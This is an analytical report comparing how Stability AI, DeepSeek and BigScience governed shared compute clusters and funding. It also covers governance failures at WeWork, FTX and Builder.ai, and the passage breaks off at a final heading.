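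A former employee told Forbes that Stability AI may not have profited, but "the broader ecosystem benefitted in a huge, huge way". The newsletter article *Instability at Stability AI* also calls the company's open models a huge benefit to the AI community. Researchers without a large budget could study and modify a leading image generator, which they could not do with OpenAI's closed model.

Openness also helped Stability AI attract money and people. In its first email to Mostaque, Coatue praised the move towards open software, and his promise of an open alternative to OpenAI quickly won over both lead investors. Prem Akkaraju, who became chief executive in 2024, said the developer network was one of the things that drew him to the job. The Munich researchers' move to the company suggests that shared projects can also help a company recruit, although access to thousands of chips may have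 mattered to them just as much.

These benefits came mostly from releasing models, and the company could have kept releasing them while giving outsiders much less time on the cluster. Free computing time is easier to justify when the outside group produces something the company needs, such as LAION's data. For other projects, the company was in effect making research grants, and a charity or university would normally set the size of a grant before paying it.

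One employee told Mathews and Garfinkle that Stability AI gave its models away for a long time and looked for revenue elsewhere. By December 2023 it was charging for commercial use, with subscriptions from $20 a month, according to CCStartup. Nicol-Schwarz reported for Sifted that it also put its most advanced models behind a paywall for business customers.

### How a quota would have caught the $2.5 million project

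If Stability AI had approved the outside project for $100,000 of compute a month, its quota at $4 per chip-hour would have been 25,000 chip-hours. The project actually used $2.5 million of compute over four months, which is $625,000 or 156,250 chip-hours a month. At a steady rate, it would have used up its monthly quota on the fifth day.

At that point the cluster's scheduling software would have held back further jobs, and the researchers would have had to request more computing time. The project could not have reached $2.5 million without several such requests or one very large one. Someone at the company would have had to decide whether to give the project six times its budget. That person might well have said yes, but the company would have known who approved the spending.

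A monthly budget report works more slowly. Without a quota, the finance chief would have seen these figures:

| End of month | Approved so far | Used so far | Over budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100,000 | $625,000 | $525,000 |
| 2 | $200,000 | $1,250,000 | $1,050,000 |
| 3 | $300,000 | $1,875,000 | $1,575,000 |
| 4 | $400,000 | $2,500,000 | $2,100,000 |

If the first report took ten days to prepare, the project would have used another $208,000 of compute before anyone read it. Stopping the project then would have limited the total to about $833,000 and freed almost $1.7 million of compute.

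However, stopping the project might not have saved cash. If the company was committed to paying for the whole cluster, it would have gained only by giving the roughly 217 freed chips to its own researchers, renting them out, or signing a smaller contract next time.

Mostaque could also have raised the quota himself, so the controls would have helped most if he did not know how much the project was using.

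### The suppliers and the 2024 rescue

By spring 2024 the company was looking for a buyer and reportedly owed cloud providers about $100 million. It had owed the same providers at least $9.6 million the previous October. At the August 2023 rate of $7 million a month, eleven months of AWS bills would come to $77 million, so the later debt is consistent with the company having largely stopped paying AWS. The reports do not break the debt down by provider or month.

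In effect, the suppliers had lent Stability AI about as much as investors had put in during the 2022 round. Unlike the investors, the suppliers could have switched off the chips. They may have waited because a company without chips would have been even less likely to pay them.

On 25 June 2024 the company announced new investment and a new chief executive, Akkaraju, who had run the visual effects company Weta Digital. The backers included the venture firm Greycroft, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Sean Parker, Facebook's first president. Coatue and Lightspeed invested again. According to CCStartup, The Wall Street Journal reported that the new investors had committed $80 million to "effectively take over" the company.

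The suppliers gave up far more than the investors put in. The Information reported that they agreed to forgive about $100 million of existing debt and $300 million of future obligations, according to Complete Music Update (2024). Silicon Canals names AWS, Google Cloud and CoreWeave among the suppliers. The Drum's *Weekly AI Recap* (2024), citing the Wall Street Journal, gives the same figure for future obligations but puts the existing debt forgiven at "as much as" $100 million. Most of the future obligations were for cloud computing.

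The $300 million equaled about three years of computing costs at the 2023 rate. A new chief executive could have closed projects and removed every outside user from the cluster, and the company would still have owed most of the money. The rescue therefore depended on the suppliers' consent. Akkaraju later attributed the deals to an "alignment of interests" but did not say what the suppliers received in return.

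The rescue also gave investors the board they had lacked under Mostaque. Parker became executive chairman, and Dana Settle of Greycroft, Colin Bryant of Coatue and Akkaraju, who had invested his own money, joined him on the board. O'Shaughnessy retired as chairman. Wong and Laforte, the interim chief executives, returned to running operations and technology, so the new owners kept some of the people who knew the business.

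In December 2024, Akkaraju claimed that the company had "a clean balance sheet, no debt, nothing" and that business was growing by triple digits (Hays, 2024, *Stability AI's new CEO, hired six months ago, says business growing*). The accounts support his claim about growth better than his claim about the balance sheet. Endole lists turnover of £43.93 million for 2024, or about $56 million, five times the $11 million that the company had forecast for 2023. Sacra's outside estimate is similar, at $50 million. The turnover may include payments from the American parent, so it may overstate sales to customers.

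Those accounts also show £65.18 million of liabilities at the end of December 2024, against assets of £23.47 million. This does not prove Akkaraju wrong, because liabilities can include customers' advance payments and money owed within the group, as well as loans, and Endole's summary does not separate them. Liabilities were higher than the year before, but the 2024 accounts cover a group of companies and the 2023 accounts only one, so the totals are not directly comparable. The company filed the 2024 accounts on 27 December 2025, almost three months after the due date on the official register.

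### A smaller company in 2026

Stability AI now sells AI tools to professionals in music, gaming and entertainment. In August 2026 it raised $76 million from investors including the three largest record companies, Universal, Warner and Sony, and the games publisher Electronic Arts. *Universal, Warner and Sony just bought into an AI model* (Dina, 2026) reports that Universal and Warner had already agreed to work with Stability AI in late 2025. The company still releases some models openly, including a family of music models that it says it trained entirely on licensed data.

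The round brought Stability AI's total funding since June 2024 to $232 million, according to its press release on PR Newswire. Under Mostaque, the company would have spent that much in about 18 months at the rate in the October 2023 forecast. The new management has made it last more than two years, helped by sales and the suppliers' concessions, though it has not published its current compute bill.

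Parker, Settle and Akkaraju remain on the board, alongside the film director James Cameron and Coatue's Thomas Laffont. Stability AI did not disclose a valuation for the latest round, so it is unclear whether the company is worth more or less than its 2022 valuation of $1 billion. The copyright cases against it continue.

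## DeepSeek and BigScience: two other ways to give researchers a cluster

Stability AI gave outsiders free computing time and had researchers scattered across several employers, so it is hard to tell how much each arrangement contributed to its troubles. Two other organisations help separate their effects. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company funded by its founder and his hedge fund, let researchers use its cluster freely but employed all of them itself. BigScience, a research project of 2021 and 2022, had contributors in 38 countries and strict rules about who could use its supercomputer.

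### A hedge fund's chips

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, made his money at High-Flyer, a hedge fund he co-founded with two university classmates that trades using mathematical models. In 2021 he began buying thousands of Nvidia chips as a side project, according to Fortune (2025), citing the Financial Times. One business partner recalled that people around him "didn't take him seriously". High-Flyer acquired more than 10,000 high-end chips before the United States restricted their sale to China. Liang compared buying them to buying a piano, saying that he could afford it and had people "eager to play music on it" (Fortune, 2025).

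Liang set up DeepSeek as a separate company in 2023 because its models had no direct connection with trading, he said in 暗涌Waves' *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023). DeepSeek trained its models on High-Flyer's clusters. According to ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, the company publicly acknowledged having 10,000 A100 chips, while the analyst Dylan Patel guessed that it had access to 50,000 newer ones. Nobody outside the company has confirmed the higher figure.

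### Free access, up to a point

The claim that DeepSeek's researchers needed no permission to use the cluster comes from Liang's July 2024 interview with a sub-brand of 36Kr, a Chinese technology publication. In ChinaTalk's full English translation, Liang says that anyone with an idea can use the training cluster's chips "anytime without approval". He adds that DeepSeek has no hierarchy or separate departments, so people can join each other's projects that interest them.

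But just before that, he says that when an idea shows potential, "we do allocate resources top-down". His main example is a method called multi-head latent attention, which reduces a language model's memory use to between 5% and 13% of what the usual design takes. A young researcher had the idea while reviewing how such designs had evolved, and needed nobody's consent to start on it. DeepSeek's management then decided to form a team, which spent months getting the method to work.

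Liang does not say how many chips a researcher could use, or for how long. A researcher who used 64 chips for a week would take up 0.64% of a 10,000-chip cluster, and colleagues might never notice. A training run on 5,000 chips would displace other work, and somebody would have to decide which took priority. Most plausibly, researchers could run small experiments without approval but needed Liang's backing for large ones.

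An AI researcher told 36Kr that most companies would decide against trying to redesign this part of a model, because so few people would have confidence in it. Free access lets a junior researcher collect some evidence before a manager can refuse. But this example is a success, and Liang gives no figures for the computing time used on failed ideas. He is also the only person in the interview who describes the access rule.

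Liang was probably the main control on waste. 36Kr describes him reading papers, writing code and joining group discussions every day, like any other researcher. A founder who does this can spot a doubtful experiment without a usage report, at least while the team is small. Mostaque's staff, by contrast, sometimes had trouble finding him.

DeepSeek's staff were also easier to supervise than Stability AI's because they seem to have worked mostly in person. The company is based in Hangzhou, in eastern China, and Liang's interviewer mentions that the office's meeting rooms have doors on both sides so that passers-by can join a discussion, a design that would be of little use to a mostly remote team. Liang also described the team behind the V2 model as "all local", but he meant that nobody on it had returned from overseas, not that everyone worked in the same building.

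### Who paid when an experiment failed

Until 2026, Liang and the hedge fund High-Flyer bore most of the cost of failed experiments. Rambler's *DeepSeek готовится к IPO в 2027 году*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, says that most of DeepSeek's funding had come from Liang's own money and High-Flyer's capital.

High-Flyer had already bought the chips, so a failed run added no rental bill. It used electricity, staff time and chips that a colleague might have wanted. The lost chip time probably mattered most. Liang told 36Kr that bans on shipments of advanced chips were the problem and that money never had been. An outside project the size of the one that used about 5% of Stability AI's cluster would have taken about 2% of High-Flyer's 10,000 chips.

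This arrangement gave Liang a good reason to watch spending but gave nobody else at DeepSeek the power to stop him. It also tied the lab to the hedge fund's fortunes. The interviewers described DeepSeek as profitable, and Liang said it priced its services slightly above cost. But a small margin on sales does not show that customers were also paying for the research.

### Outside money with few outside votes

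In March 2025 Liang was turning investors away. He wanted DeepSeek to keep the spirit of a science project and feared that investors would influence its decisions, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *DeepSeek може випустити нову ШІ-модель у квітні, засновник не хоче продавати акції*, another account of Wall Street Journal reporting. He was especially cautious about investors with links to the state, which he thought would make it harder for DeepSeek's models to spread abroad.

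By May 2026 Liang had changed his mind about outside money. He warned prospective investors that without more funding DeepSeek would struggle to keep its leading specialists and expand its computing capacity, Rambler reports. In June the company raised more than 50 billion yuan, about $7.4 billion, in its first round of outside funding. Liang supplied roughly 20 billion yuan of that himself.

Most of the other investors received no votes. They had to put their money into a limited partnership that Liang manages and leave it there for five years, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* (2026). Although Liang had been wary of state-linked investors, he gave the only outside votes in the round to China's state-backed AI investment fund, which invested directly in DeepSeek and is exempt from the five-year lock-up. These terms come from press reports, and The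 Paypers' *DeepSeek raises USD 7 bln in debut funding round* notes that Reuters could not verify them independently.

A second, larger round followed that autumn. It valued DeepSeek at about 500 billion yuan before the new money and was due to raise 100 billion yuan, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek doubles funding round to 100bn yuan as valuation holds steady*. Existing and new shareholders each supplied about half.

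| | First outside round | Second outside round |
|---|---|---|
| Money raised | More than 50 billion yuan | About 100 billion yuan |
| Valuation | More than $50 billion | About $86 billion |
| Liang's stake | 81.65% in June 2026 | 67.4% in November 2026 |

The Straits Times' *DeepSeek founder worth US$55 billion after latest fundraising* (2026) cites company registry filings for the stakes. They fit the reported terms, because if a company worth 500 billion yuan sells 100 billion yuan of new shares, an 81.65% holder who buys none ends up with 68%. Liang may have more votes than his 67.4% stake suggests if the filings leave out shares held by the partnership he manages.

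The two rounds therefore changed who bears losses much more than who makes decisions. If DeepSeek now loses 100 million yuan on a failed training run, other shareholders bear about 33 million, and most of those who joined in June have no vote on whether to try again. They have some influence over future funding, but Liang was choosing carefully among investors and could turn some away.

DeepSeek is building a data centre in Inner Mongolia with at least 160,000 of Huawei's best AI chips, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek set to raise at least $15 billion in Tencent-backed funding* (2026). That is at least 16 times as many chips as in High-Flyer's original stockpile, though the two kinds of chip differ in power. The company also expects to restructure before a possible stock-market listing in 2027, which could change who holds its votes.

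Liang still describes a relaxed workplace with no performance targets or overtime, according to an August 2026 report in Fortune (Royle, 2026). It is unclear from this whether researchers can still use the cluster without approval. Free access would be harder to maintain in a much larger company, because Liang could no longer follow most of the experiments himself.

### Five million hours on a public supercomputer

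BigScience began with a grant of computing time. In late 2020 and early 2021, Thomas Wolf, co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, talked with two people responsible for Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer. One was from GENCI, the public body that buys such machines, and the other was from IDRIS, the centre that runs it. Hugging Face and French researchers applied for 5 million hours in February 2021, according to a history by BigScience. Jean Zay had close to 2,700 AI chips at the time. If these were chip-hours, the request was equivalent to using every chip for about 77 days.

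GENCI awarded BigScience the computing time for a research proposal, so BigScience did not have to sell anything to pay for it. In its application, BigScience promised openness, inclusion and responsibility, and proposed to let people outside the richest American labs help build and study a large language model. The resulting model, BLOOM, has 176 billion parameters (the numbers set during training) and covers 46 human languages.

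Public accounts disagree about how much computing BLOOM took. *Release of largest trained open-science multilingual language model ever*, an announcement by France's national research organisation, CNRS, says training took 5 million hours. *BLOOM* (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, 2022) gives 1,082,990 hours, and GENCI repeats that number. The lower figure fits the hardware much better. The team used 384 chips for about three and a half months, or roughly 980,000 chip-hours (1.06 million with the 32 spare chips). CNRS probably mistook the size of the grant for the size of the training run.

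Le Scao and colleagues estimate that the final run produced 37% of the carbon emissions from all BigScience's work on Jean Zay, and that test runs and evaluation produced the rest. If emissions were proportional to computing hours, the whole project used about 2.9 million hours. This figure is rough because the team ran some early tests on older chips.

Some of those tests failed. When the engineers tried to train a model with 104 billion parameters on the older chips, the calculations became unstable and the training could not recover. They suspected the number format and later switched to one with a wider range of values, which solved the problem. The public grant covered the computing time for the failed runs. The engineers published a detailed log of the problems they met while training BLOOM, so outsiders can see much more of what went wrong there than at DeepSeek or Stability AI.

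### Who could start a job

Joining BigScience did not automatically give a researcher access to the Jean Zay supercomputer. According to BigScience, "quite strong" national restrictions meant that even members of the group working on large-scale training did not get automatic access, though they could take part in the technical discussions.

The grant also restricted what the project could run. BigScience's *On the collaborative task and the compute facilities usage* explains that every experiment had to stay within the scope of the application Hugging Face had filed. The project could propose more users, but it had to discuss each case with the supercomputer's administrators and a steering committee for the public infrastructure. That committee could also veto the use of particular data on the machines by a two-thirds vote, according to the BigScience organisation document that set out its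 powers and membership rules.

Ordinary applicants for access to Jean Zay must get forms signed by the head of their research unit and their IT security officer, according to documentation that users wrote for one another. Background checks can add one or two months. IPSL, a French climate research institute, tells its researchers to expect a wait of about three weeks if they are French and up to several months if they are not. BigScience had a special arrangement, so its members' waits may have been different.

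A researcher at DeepSeek could try a new idea the same afternoon, while a foreign researcher at BigScience might have needed a colleague with an account to run it. The French system made unauthorised use much less likely but would have been a poor way to test dozens of small ideas quickly. BigScience partly avoided this problem by looking for other computing power for tasks that did not need hundreds of chips at once.

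### Consensus, with a company behind it

BigScience started with 10 working groups and ended with 30, covering subjects such as data, model design, evaluation and law. Each group's chairs organised its work, and all the chairs held a call every two weeks. *BigScience* (Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues, 2022) describes decision-making by consensus. Before going ahead with a decision, a group was supposed to address the concerns of everyone directly affected and everyone with relevant expertise.

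This worked less well when there was a deadline. The training data had to be ready by the time the supercomputer was available, so groups had to do work in parallel that they should have done in sequence. They needed rules for handling data before they chose sources, and sources before they could clean and analyse the text. When consensus was too slow, Hugging Face often assigned its own resources to solve the problem. Akiki and colleagues doubt that the project would have achieved what it did without those resources.

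More than half a dozen full-time Hugging Face employees ran the training from start to finish, and the company paid for all the infrastructure beyond Jean Zay's computing time, according to Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training*. Two more employees managed the programme, one of them part-time.

Volunteers did much of the work on BLOOM's data and evaluation, but the most expensive part depended on a small paid team, so it is misleading to say that a thousand volunteers trained the model. More than 1,200 people registered and received access to the project's communication channels. Akiki and colleagues could trace direct contributions to the released work from 365 of them, about 30%. Others may have helped in discussions that left no such trace.

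Only 24 people answered the organisers' survey at the end of the project. They rated communication within working groups highly and communication between groups much lower, and many wanted more steering. Almost 70% said they would join a follow-up project. People who had lost interest were probably less likely to answer, so the complaints are more informative than the praise.

### After BLOOM

BigScience held its last workshop in May 2022 and released BLOOM in early July. Its organisers counted at least 16 research papers besides those on the model and its data. Several groups carried on, and the project led to two further open collaborations, BigCode and BigLAM. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025), a study of 14 open language-model projects, credits BigScience with pioneering ways to govern and license such models. It singles out the project's Responsible AI License,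 which limits harmful uses.

France also kept investing in the supercomputer. A later extension quadrupled its AI resources, according to CNRS's *Jean Zay supercomputer*. BLOOM is now mainly of historical interest, but the project is still a useful record of how a large group without a common employer shared a cluster.

### What distance does to research

BigScience shows that a scattered group can finish a large project. Nobody tested whether the same people would have done better in one building, though two large studies in other settings come closer to making that comparison.

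In *Remote collaboration fuses fewer breakthrough ideas* (2023), Yiling Lin, Carl Benedikt Frey and Lingfei Wu analysed 20 million research papers and 4 million patent applications from the past half-century. They found that teams spread across cities were less likely to make breakthrough discoveries than teams in one place, and that this held across fields, periods and team sizes. Members of remote teams tended to collaborate on late-stage technical tasks and were less likely to work together on forming ideas and designing the research.

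These findings are correlations, because teams are not assigned to cities at random. Researchers may work at a distance because a project needs a particular specialist or because funders prefer international partnerships. Still, the finding about tasks suggests that an AI lab's remote staff may be able to run evaluations or improve training code with little difficulty, while a new model design may benefit more from people who meet every day. The researcher's idea at DeepSeek fits that pattern, but one case proves very little.

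*The effects of remote work on collaboration among information workers* (Longqi Yang and colleagues, 2022) provides stronger evidence of cause and effect. The researchers studied the emails, calendars, messages and calls of 61,182 Microsoft employees in the United States during the first half of 2020. Some employees had worked remotely before the pandemic, which let the researchers separate the effect of the company's move to remote work from other effects of the pandemic. The move made collaboration more static and divided. The share of collaboration time employees spent with people in other groups fell by about a quarter.

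Microsoft's engineers and managers do work similar to that of many AI lab staff, so this result probably applies to labs to some extent. But the study covers only a few months of an emergency, and it measures communication rather than the quality of the work. The low ratings for communication between groups in BigScience's survey are consistent with the Microsoft result. In a lab with a shared cluster, two groups that rarely talk may spend computing time on the same experiment, which could be expensive.

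### Employers, managers, accounts and laws

A distributed team may also lack a common employer. BigScience never became a legal entity. Akiki and colleagues explain that this made it easier for many people in industry to join, because they often didn't need formal approval from their managers. It made joining harder for people at companies whose lawyers had a strong say in what employees did. The project also had no way to pay contributors or cover expenses such as licence fees.

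An informal arrangement like this is riskier for a startup than for an open project. If a university employs a scientist who works on a company's models, the university and the company may both expect to own the result. They need to agree on who owns it and who may publish before the scientist gets an account on the cluster.

Reporting lines are a separate problem. A working-group chair at BigScience could persuade volunteers to finish a task but not order them to, and the volunteers also had deadlines at their own jobs. Liang could run DeepSeek without departments because everyone was on his payroll and he could move people when a project needed them. A company that works with outsiders can get closer to that control by naming one employee to answer for each project's work and computing costs, even if that employee does not manage the scientists.

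People can also keep their access after their work ends. BigScience invited participants into Hugging Face's company chat system as guests, and everyone could read its shared documents by default. That suited an open project, but in a company a guest account may stay open for years because the guest never formally leaves a job there. Jean Zay's rules are stricter. IPSL tells students to file a new request when their status changes, which is a nuisance for them but lets administrators check whether they still need access. A company could do much the same by giving every outside account an end date, such as the last day of the project's quota.

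National laws can limit what a contributor may do even when everyone on the project agrees. French security rules affected who could use Jean Zay, and American export controls limited which chips DeepSeek could buy. BigScience brought together 30 legal scholars for a week to study the rules that might apply to its work in different countries. A startup with researchers in five countries may have to check whether each of them can lawfully log in to the cluster and handle its data. If one of them cannot, a colleague will have to run the experiments, and the usage records will attribute the computing time to that colleague, who did not design the work.

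## WeWork, FTX and Builder.ai: governance failures at other young technology firms

WeWork, which took office space on long leases and let it out by the desk, failed in its attempt to list on the stock market in 2019. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, went bankrupt in November 2022. Builder.ai, which sold custom apps that it said AI helped to build, became insolvent in May 2025. Of the three, WeWork most closely resembles an AI lab under founder control. Its co-founder and chief executive, Adam Neumann, held most of the votes while the company committed to years of payments that it could not easily cancel.

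### Neumann's votes and his dealings with WeWork

WeWork's parent, The We Company, published its prospectus, the *S-1*, in August 2019. It describes one class of shares with one vote each and two classes with 20 votes each. According to Calcalist's *WeWork's Prospectus*, Neumann owned 113.5 million of the 20-vote shares, which gave him about 2.27 billion votes.

The We Company told investors that the high-vote holders would keep their majority until Neumann's high-vote shares, including any he passed to certain relatives and associates, fell below 5% of all shares. This limit gave investors very little protection. With 20 votes a share, a single holder needs about 4.8% of the equity to outvote everyone else, so Neumann would have lost his majority at almost the same point without the limit.

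SoftBank, the Japanese technology group that was WeWork's largest backer, and its Vision Fund together owned about 27% of the equity but cast only about 7% of the votes, according to Chicago Business Litigation Lawyer Blog's *Delaware Court Dismisses WeWork’s Breach of Fiduciary Duty Claims against Investor Softbank*. The Delaware court agreed that Neumann, rather than SoftBank, had been the controlling shareholder before the rescue of October 2019. The board's minutes had described him that way.

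Neumann also did business with WeWork. The company leased four properties that he partly owned, and signed three of those leases almost immediately after he bought his stakes. It had paid about $16 million under the leases, Calcalist reports, and received $11.6 million back in 2018 towards the cost of fitting out the buildings. He had also borrowed from the company and sold it intellectual property, according to Bloomberg Law's *WeWork Gave Founder Loans as It Paid Him Rent, IPO Filing Shows* (2019).

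WeWork required any significant new deal of this kind to have either the unanimous consent of the audit committee or the approval of a majority of the board, The We Company explained. The board vote was weak protection against Neumann, who could elect and remove the directors. Some directors also had conflicts of interest. The We Company disclosed that Steven Langman, for example, had co-founded an investment group that ran a property fund with WeWork, and that the board awarded him 454,546 shares for his services in April 2019.

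The sums in Neumann's leases were small for a company of WeWork's size. The leases mattered mainly as a warning to investors that the board had let its chief executive rent property to the company he ran.

### How the listing cost him his job

WeWork needed the listing to pay for its growth. It lost about $690 million in the first half of 2019 on revenue of $1.54 billion, according to Bisnow's *Here’s Everything You Need To Know From WeWork’s Landmark IPO Prospectus*. The Los Angeles Times (2019) reported that banks were arranging a $6 billion credit line, but WeWork could draw on it only if the listing raised at least $3 billion by the end of the year.

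Public investors had more influence over WeWork than SoftBank had through its votes, because they could refuse to buy shares. SoftBank had invested in January 2019 at a valuation of $47 billion. By mid-September, people close to the listing expected a valuation as low as $15 billion, and both lead banks had doubts about going ahead, according to Fortune (2019).

On 13 September WeWork halved the votes on its high-vote shares and promised to let the board remove Neumann as chief executive. Axios' *WeWork reins in CEO to save IPO* (2019) reported that the company also planned to appoint an independent director. Neumann would still have held a majority of the votes, Associated Press (2019) noted, so he could have replaced any directors who tried to remove him.

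*WeWork CEO Adam Neumann Stepping Down* (Davis, 2019) reports that WeWork postponed the listing despite these changes, and that directors pressed Neumann to step aside. The Real Deal (2019) reported that his main opponent was Masayoshi Son, SoftBank's founder, who had previously championed him. According to GlobeSt (2019), Neumann resigned as chief executive on 24 September and accepted three votes a share, which ended his majority.

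| Date in 2019 | Votes per high-vote share | Equity a single high-vote holder needs for a majority | Did Neumann have a majority? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 August | 20 | Just over 4.8% | Yes |
| 13 September | 10 | Just over 9.1% | Yes |
| 24 September | 3 | Just over 25% | No |

A month later SoftBank agreed to rescue WeWork. SoftBank and the Vision Fund gained the right to name five of the ten directors, and Neumann let the board vote his founder shares, according to an opinion published by the Delaware Courts. SoftBank also agreed to buy $3 billion of stock from existing investors, including almost $1 billion from Neumann. It later backed out, WeWork and Neumann sued, and SoftBank settled by buying half as much stock at the same price, the Los Angeles Times reported in *SoftBank settles WeWork lawsuit, leaving embattled co-founder with windfall* (2021).

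SoftBank and the directors saw the warning signs in the voting structure, the losses and the related-party deals well before the public did. But before September 2019, only Neumann had secure power to change any of these. The directors got him to leave, but Fortune (2019) argued that this "wasn't guaranteed" because they lacked the power they should have had. He left once the company could not raise money under him, much as Mostaque did at Stability AI.

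### Empty desks and idle chips

WeWork's American leases initially ran for about 15 years on average. The company could not leave most of its long leases early, but most of its members could cancel with as little as a month's notice. At the end of June 2019 WeWork owed at least $47.2 billion in future lease payments, The We Company disclosed, while customers had committed to $4 billion of future revenue, according to Bisnow.

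Spread evenly over 15 years, the lease payments come to about $3.1 billion a year, roughly equal to WeWork's annual revenue at its 2019 rate. This comparison somewhat overstates the problem, because some of the leases were for desks that had not yet opened.

An AI lab faces a similar mismatch if it must pay for a large amount of computing whether or not it uses the chips, while its customers pay by the month. Investors could compare the lab's compute commitments with the revenue its customers have promised by contract, a test they might also have applied to WeWork.

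WeWork's leases are an imperfect comparison for AI compute contracts. WeWork leased offices to rent them out, so an empty desk was lost revenue. An AI lab uses part of its compute for research, which may produce a better model but earns nothing while it is under way. If sales fell, the lab could therefore cut research and use those chips to serve customers or, if its contract allows, resell the capacity. Compute contracts are also shorter than WeWork's leases, at up to seven years in CoreWeave's case, though AI chips lose value much faster than office buildings.

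WeWork's obligations were spread across many landlords and subsidiaries. The parent company guaranteed some leases only up to a limit, so a landlord could not always pursue it for the full rent. An AI lab, by contrast, may owe most of its money to one or two cloud companies. Those suppliers can halt its work more easily, but the lab has fewer creditors to persuade in a crisis. Stability AI, for example, needed only a few suppliers to agree to its rescue.

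Bankruptcy law also treats leases and cloud contracts differently. An American company in bankruptcy can use section 365 of the Bankruptcy Code to shed burdensome leases, as the law firm Cadwalader explains. WeWork did this after filing for bankruptcy in November 2023. The code also limits a landlord's claim for lost future rent to no more than three years' worth. It has no such cap for ordinary service contracts, so a cloud provider could claim more of what a bankrupt lab had promised to pay, less whatever it earned by renting the chips to someone else.

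### FTX: six hundred investors and no list of bank accounts

FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, controlled both the exchange and Alameda Research, a trading firm. John J. Ray III, an insolvency specialist who had worked on Enron's collapse, took over as chief executive on 11 November 2022, and FTX filed for bankruptcy the same day. Six days later, Ray told the court in the *Declaration of John J. Ray III in Support of Chapter 11 Petitions* (2022) that he had never seen "such a complete failure of corporate controls".

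Bankman-Fried did not need super-voting shares to control the group, because he owned about 75% of the company behind the main exchange, 53% of the American business and 90% of Alameda. About 600 outside investors shared the remaining 25% of the main company, an average of 0.04% each. Ray knew of no investor besides the co-founders with more than 2% of any part of the group. Investors with such small stakes had little reason to pay for close monitoring, and could not have outvoted him if they had found a problem.

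Ray understood that many companies in the FTX group had never held a board meeting. The group had no accurate list of its bank accounts or of who could sign for them. It outsourced its accounting and generally did not forecast its cash. Staff requested payments in an online chat, where various supervisors approved them with personalised emojis. Ray's team could only estimate the group's cash on the day it filed for bankruptcy, at about $564 million.

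FTX's staff records were just as poor. The company mixed employees of different companies with outside contractors, and Ray could not produce a full list of who worked there or on what terms. Some presumed employees could not be found. A distributed AI lab could have the same problem if it keeps no record of who employs the people using its cluster.

Ray wrote the declaration less than a week into the job, and he warned that the investigation had only begun. Much of his account of the past relied on what others had told him, but he could see for himself that basic records were missing.

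Many of these failures, such as approving payments with an emoji, could occur at an honest but careless company. Ray also reported software that concealed the misuse of customers' funds, and a secret exemption that protected Alameda from some of the exchange's automatic liquidation rules, both of which are much harder to explain as carelessness.

A New York jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy in November 2023. The verdict established intent, which the missing minutes and bank lists could not prove. Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison the following March and found that customers had lost $8 billion, investors $1.7 billion and lenders $1.3 billion.

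Better controls would have made the fraud harder to carry out, though they might not have stopped it. Alameda's chief executive, Caroline Ellison, and FTX's co-founders Gary Wang and Nishad Singh pleaded guilty to their parts in it. Requiring a second signature on a payment offers little protection if the second signer is also involved in the fraud. But Ray believed that many other employees, including some senior executives, did not know about the missing money. An accounting department with access to the bank records would have given some of them a chance to find out.

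LedgerX, a derivatives business licensed by an American regulator, did better than the rest of the group. It appeared to be solvent, and Ray excluded it from his finding that Bankman-Fried and Wang controlled access to the main businesses' digital assets. LedgerX held about $303 million of the $564 million in cash, most of it restricted. It had the same ultimate owner as the rest of FTX's American business, so regulation probably explains some of the difference.

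Bankman-Fried publicly owned both FTX and Alameda, a firm that traded on it, which gave outsiders one warning. Only insiders knew how Alameda was using customers' money. Investors lacked the votes to intervene, but customers could withdraw their deposits, and many did in early November 2022. Even then, a change of control required Bankman-Fried's agreement. According to Ray, he gave it at about 4:30 in the morning, after consulting lawyers and his father.

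Unlike FTX, an AI lab does not normally hold billions of dollars of customers' deposits. Its founder can still waste investors' money or spend customers' advance payments, and poor records would make either harder to detect.

### Builder.ai: missing revenue and a lender that acted

Sachin Dev Duggal founded Builder.ai in London in 2016, originally as Engineer.ai, and led it until early 2025. The company raised more than $450 million from investors including Microsoft and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund. Customers described the app they wanted to an AI assistant called Natasha, and the company built it by combining ready-made components with work by human developers.

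The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2019 that Builder.ai had exaggerated its AI and relied mostly on human engineers, citing current and former staff. A former executive had made similar allegations in a lawsuit. Investors therefore had a public warning almost six years before the company collapsed, but they invested most of the money it raised after that report.

After Builder.ai collapsed, a claim spread online that 700 engineers in India had posed as its AI. Gergely Orosz, who writes the software newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, interviewed former engineers in June 2025 and found no support for it. They described a real AI assistant that used commercial language models, a team that built internal software, and a large network of outside developers in several countries who wrote customers' apps. Builder.ai had openly sold the work of human developers. The evidence does support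 the complaint that the company oversold its automation.

Builder.ai's revenue figures did more damage. In February 2025 Manpreet Ratia, an investor, replaced Duggal as chief executive, though Duggal stayed on the board. The company then cut its revenue figures for both 2023 and 2024 by about three-quarters, from $180 million to about $45 million for 2023 and from an estimated $220 million to about $55 million for 2024, according to press reports that May.

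Builder.ai also owed about $85 million to Amazon and $30 million to Microsoft, the Financial Times reported. Together, these debts were about twice its corrected 2024 revenue. Like Stability AI, it had let its cloud bills grow far beyond what its sales could support, but it was not training its own large models. Some of the debt may have come from reselling cloud hosting.

Viola Credit, an Israeli firm that had led a $50 million loan to Builder.ai, took $37 million from the company's accounts in May 2025. That left about $5 million, too little to pay staff and keep operating, and Builder.ai announced that it would enter insolvency proceedings. Viola's loan contract gave it a direct claim on the cash, while the shareholders had to rely on the board. But Viola was acting to recover its own money, and the withdrawal left the new chief executive no time to try to rescue the company.

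Bloomberg reported at the end of May that Builder.ai and VerSe Innovation, an Indian media company, had billed each other for similar amounts to inflate sales. VerSe denied this. The Financial Times reported that federal prosecutors in New York had asked Builder.ai for its financial statements, accounting policies and customer lists. Builder.ai's American company filed for bankruptcy in Delaware in June 2025.

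Builder.ai is weaker evidence about founder control than WeWork or FTX. Duggal had considerable influence, but he stepped down as chief executive three months before the collapse, and his successor corrected the figures. The delay in correcting them may have depended more on how long investors accepted them than on how many votes Duggal held.

### Why investors put up with it

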